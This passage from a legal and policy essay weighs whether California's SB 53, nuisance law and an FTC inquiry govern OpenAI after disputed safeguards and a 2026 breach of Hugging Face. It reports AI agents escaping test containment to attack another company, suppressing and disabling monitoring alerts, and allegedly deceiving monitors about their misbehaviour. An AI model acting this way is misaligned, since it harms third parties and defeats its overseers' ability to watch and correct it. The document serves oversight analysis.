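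Those safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The dispute was about a different set, meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required this second set for any model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put it in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If both claims are true, OpenAI broke its own framework, which is a violation of state law under SB 53.

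OpenAI answered that the campaign group had misread the framework. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

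The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked the ability to complete tasks autonomously, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for it. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

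OpenAI seems to have treated uncertainty about cyber capability differently from uncertainty about long-range autonomy. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it. Nolan reports that OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. In that case, it relied on substitute tests and assumed the model fell short. The difference is partly justified because the model had passed the hacking tests but not the autonomy tests. How well this justification holds up depends on the quality of the autonomy tests, and OpenAI was still working on better ones.

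The Attorney General had the most power to respond. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety and transparency but would not confirm or deny an investigation. If there was one, it had produced no clear public answer by August 10, when the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee still could not tell whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

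The reactions are a fairly encouraging sign that the rule has authority. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It did not argue, as it could have, that California has no right to enforce a company's internal policy or that the framework was only a statement of aims. OpenAI and its critics all treated the framework as binding on the company and disagreed only about what it meant.

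There is much less sign that the framework controlled what the company did. The release went ahead, and the company that made the promise was also the first to interpret it. The working rule may be that a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour at release, as long as it does so openly. That is far looser than a duty to follow the framework, and it would most benefit developers with vaguely worded frameworks.

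OpenAI may instead have meant the narrower reading all along, which would fit the evidence just as well. In that case, it kept its promise and officials had nothing to enforce. The best evidence would be notes from the drafting of the framework in early 2025, or records of staff applying the narrower reading before anyone objected. Later releases could also test this explanation. If OpenAI adds the extra safeguards to the first model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, its reading was a real rule that it was prepared to follow even when that meant extra work. If it instead cites a further condition that the model does not meet, the Midas Project's suspicion will be much more plausible.

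OpenAI's handling of the text since February counts slightly against it. A company that finds an ambiguity in a legally binding document would normally correct it, but Zhu had seen no correction by September. The system card explained the intended meaning for one model, but the wording in the framework itself is still unclear.

If the dispute reaches a court, the judge will have to decide whether to read unclear wording for or against the developer that wrote it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it, but they tend to read an ambiguous penal statute in favour of the accused. A safety framework resembles both, since the company writes it and the state imposes penalties for breaking it. SB 53 does not settle which approach applies. Developers would have a reason to write precisely if courts read ambiguity against them, and a reason to stay vague if courts read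 it in their favour.

### Why the Hugging Face breach went unreported under SB 53

In the second, much more serious case, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI announced the breach on July 21. It did not have to report the breach to the state under SB 53 because the state's position was that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

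The definition of a critical safety incident makes that position easy to understand. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and even a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported such harm from the breach.

Only the last category is open to argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, which is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. An official reading the law broadly could have said that a model able to escape and attack another company had demonstrated the increased risk, but the state chose the narrower reading.

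SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a wider duty. Developers would have had to report a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Pho that signing that narrower law instead had been a mistake. This history supports the official's reading and means the gap came from a political choice, not from lax enforcement.

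In this case, the operational code seems to match the text of SB 53, which requires a developer that loses control of a model to tell the state only if the consequences are terrible. But the text does not match what many people thought the law was for.

OpenAI's public announcement in July is poor evidence that developers feel bound to disclose such incidents whatever the law requires. Hugging Face had found the intrusion and informed OpenAI, so the company could hardly have kept it secret. Incidents that no outsider noticed are a better test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it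 knows about.

One disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which outsiders were unlikely to discover on their own. But the state had already opened an investigation and served a subpoena, so the company may have wanted to publish the finding before a prosecutor did.

### What California sued for

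California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California's laws (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General cited two laws at the head of his complaint: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither was written with AI in mind. He did not cite SB 53 there, and he does not mention it in his opening paragraphs, which rely on allegations of misleading statements and danger to the public.

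SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" conduct, a prosecutor can treat violations of other statutes as unfair competition. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalises that conduct if the policies include the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53. If they are only internal manuals, SB 53 may have no part in the case.

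Under its deception theory, the state argues that OpenAI misled people by saying that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring. According to the state, the environments were flawed, and staff ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The nuisance theory does not require a false statement. The state argues that testing dangerous models without adequate containment is a public nuisance, which is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to. The California Department of Justice made this argument when it announced the suit, objecting that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

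Nuisance is the only rule discussed so far that gives a developer no reason to promise less. A company can lower its risk of violating SB 53 by writing a vague framework, and its risk of a deception claim by saying nothing about its safety. Neither tactic helps against a nuisance claim that its experiments endanger other people's computers.

The remedies are also wider than SB 53's fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of customers a company misled. Nuisance claims can also be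 expensive. In 2019, three companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance claim brought by Californian cities and counties.

### Why SB 53 stayed in the background

The obvious reading is that SB 53 did not forbid what OpenAI did, so the state had to turn to older law. If so, SB 53 has a gap, at least for dangerous conduct during testing, and general law fills it only after something has gone wrong.

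A prosecutor might have based the case on nuisance and unfair competition rather than SB 53 even if OpenAI had plainly violated SB 53. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models is worth more to the state than a $1 million penalty. Misleading statements are also easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law, because the state need only show that the public was likely to be deceived. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A case based on nuisance and unfair competition also gives the federal task force on state AI laws much less to attack.

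If Bonta later adds a claim under SB 53, perhaps after seeing more of OpenAI's records, he probably left it out at first for tactical reasons or for lack of evidence. If he never adds one, even with the records in hand, the gap in the law becomes the better explanation. Whether the legislature amends SB 53 will also be evidence, since lawmakers who think it already covers such conduct have little reason to change it.

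The state's positions are also in some tension. In August an official placed the breach below the threshold for a critical safety incident. In November, as Boone quotes him, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the language of SB 53's fourth category. He was describing a wider set of incidents than the one in July, so the statements do not flatly contradict each other. But if some of those other incidents met the definition, OpenAI had 15 days to report each one. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it did.

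### OpenAI's defence and its change of position

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

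Even if these arguments are right, OpenAI may still have owed the public some duty of care. The first argument concerns how much care was required. If every developer has trouble controlling its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the rest. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the owner of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm pointed out that few tugs carried working radios, which would have brought a weather warning. The court held the owner liable anyway because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Common practice is still relevant, and other developers' records could help OpenAI if they show similar escapes from better-defended test environments.

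The second argument, about improvements since July, mostly affects the remedy, because a judge has less reason to order changes the company has already made. But the improvements don't change whether its earlier statements were misleading.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the investigation. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, OpenAI accepted the state's right to ask but gave it very little, so the state had authority without much control. Many investigations also start this way, because companies negotiate over a subpoena's scope before they hand over sensitive records, and only seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit. A judge's order to produce the records would be more informative, particularly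 if OpenAI obeyed it promptly.

OpenAI has changed its position on SB 53. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had joined a comparable European or federal scheme. After the breach, it called for California to strengthen the law. A company that asks a legislature for a stricter rule is treating the legislature as entitled to make one, so OpenAI's request supports the law's authority.

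The call is weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do, because the company was under investigation when it made the call and a stricter law would also bind its competitors. Its position will be stronger evidence once there is a detailed bill. A duty to report any escape from a test environment would have covered OpenAI's own incidents, more than 80 by the state's count, so supporting that clause would mean accepting a burden on itself. OpenAI could also start sending the state such reports now, without waiting for an amendment.

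### The federal inquiry

An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is a second test of whether general law can fill the gap. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began the inquiry over the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Congress has given the FTC no special powers over frontier AI, so the agency is relying on its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive practices.

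The FTC's authority over deceptive advertising could give force to pledges that otherwise have none. If a company advertises that it keeps the White House or Seoul pledges but does not, the agency can call the advertisement deceptive. In Reisman's terms, the FTC would supply the control intention that the pledges lacked.

Consumer law doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach well, though. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may never have thought about how OpenAI isolates its unreleased models. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, but the immediate victim in July was another company. The agency would have an easier case over a statement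 about a product people use, such as a promise that a chatbot has certain safeguards.

The inquiry shows something about authority, because federal officials evidently think ordinary law applies to developers' safety claims, even while the administration disputes the states' right to pass special laws on AI. It shows almost nothing yet about control. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, but companies routinely give investors such warnings. An actual change in testing or in public claims would be better evidence, especially at a developer that had received no subpoena.

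### Where the method can mislead

Incidents are a biased sample of what happens under a rule. If developers promise a certain test for 50 new models in a year and staff run it on time for 47, outsiders might notice one of the three failures and make it a scandal. A researcher who studies only incidents would find one breach and no other cases, although developers kept the promise 94% of the time. The researcher would also miss the two unnoticed failures, which might reveal more about how staff behave when they are not being watched.

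Dramatic cases also attract unusual reactions. An attorney general may sue over an attack that made headlines around the world and ignore a dozen less newsworthy violations, so the OpenAI lawsuit doesn't show that California will respond to every loss of control. Small disputes, such as some in the Midas Project's log, help correct for this. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is in some ways more typical than the Hugging Face one, because nobody was harmed and the argument was about a few words in a policy.

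Silence is harder to interpret than action, but a rough calculation can help. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that a prosecutor's office does or does not enforce developers' frameworks. Investigations are slow, so even an office that enforces them might have an 80% chance of taking no public action within six months of a breach. An office that does not enforce them will certainly take none. After six months of silence, the probability that the office enforces frameworks is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), or about 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. If an enforcing office has only a 20% chance of staying silent for two years, the probability after two years of silence is about 17%, and the evaluator can reasonably begin to conclude that nobody is enforcing the rule. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few months without public action after February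 2026 were weak evidence that SB 53 was not being enforced. The calculation also assumes that the office knew about the breach and considered it a breach.

Silence from others is also hard to interpret. A large customer that stays with OpenAI after the breach may think the company did nothing wrong, or may have no good alternative. Competitors that had similar incidents of their own had a reason to keep quiet.

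Whether a rule appears to be in force can depend on whose reactions are counted. Reisman looked mainly at people with the power to make a norm effective. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, his approach would give the Attorney General's silence more weight than the objections of the Midas Project and Encode. This is sensible for measuring control but less so for measuring authority, because people who cannot punish a developer still belong to the community whose expectations matter.

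The California case is unfinished, and the complaint contains allegations, not findings. The outcome will also need interpretation, because the same result could reflect a judge's view of the rule, the evidence, or the parties' wish to avoid a trial.

| Possible outcome | Bearing on authority | Bearing on control |
|---|---|---|
| The court orders changes and OpenAI makes them | Strong support for the state's right to police testing under general law | Strong, if outside assessors confirm the changes |
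| OpenAI settles without admitting fault | Little, since it may only want to avoid the cost of a trial | Depends on whether the terms require changes that someone can check |
| The court rules that nuisance law does not cover AI testing | Weakens that use of the law, though the legislature could still act | None from this case, and more pressure to amend SB 53 |
| The court finds that OpenAI took adequate care | Leaves the duty intact, since the company won by meeting it | Depends on whether it took that care because of the duty |

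Such cases often end in a settlement, which would leave an evaluator with a payment and no agreed reason for it, much as Cosmos 954 did for students of space law. Other developers' conduct might then be more revealing than OpenAI's. If Anthropic, Google and Meta tightened the isolation of their test environments soon after November 16, and could show that they had not already planned to, the lawsuit would have helped to set a working rule before any judge ruled. However, they had been on notice since July, and a developer that checked its own systems the week it read about the breach would have been responding to the danger rather than to the state.
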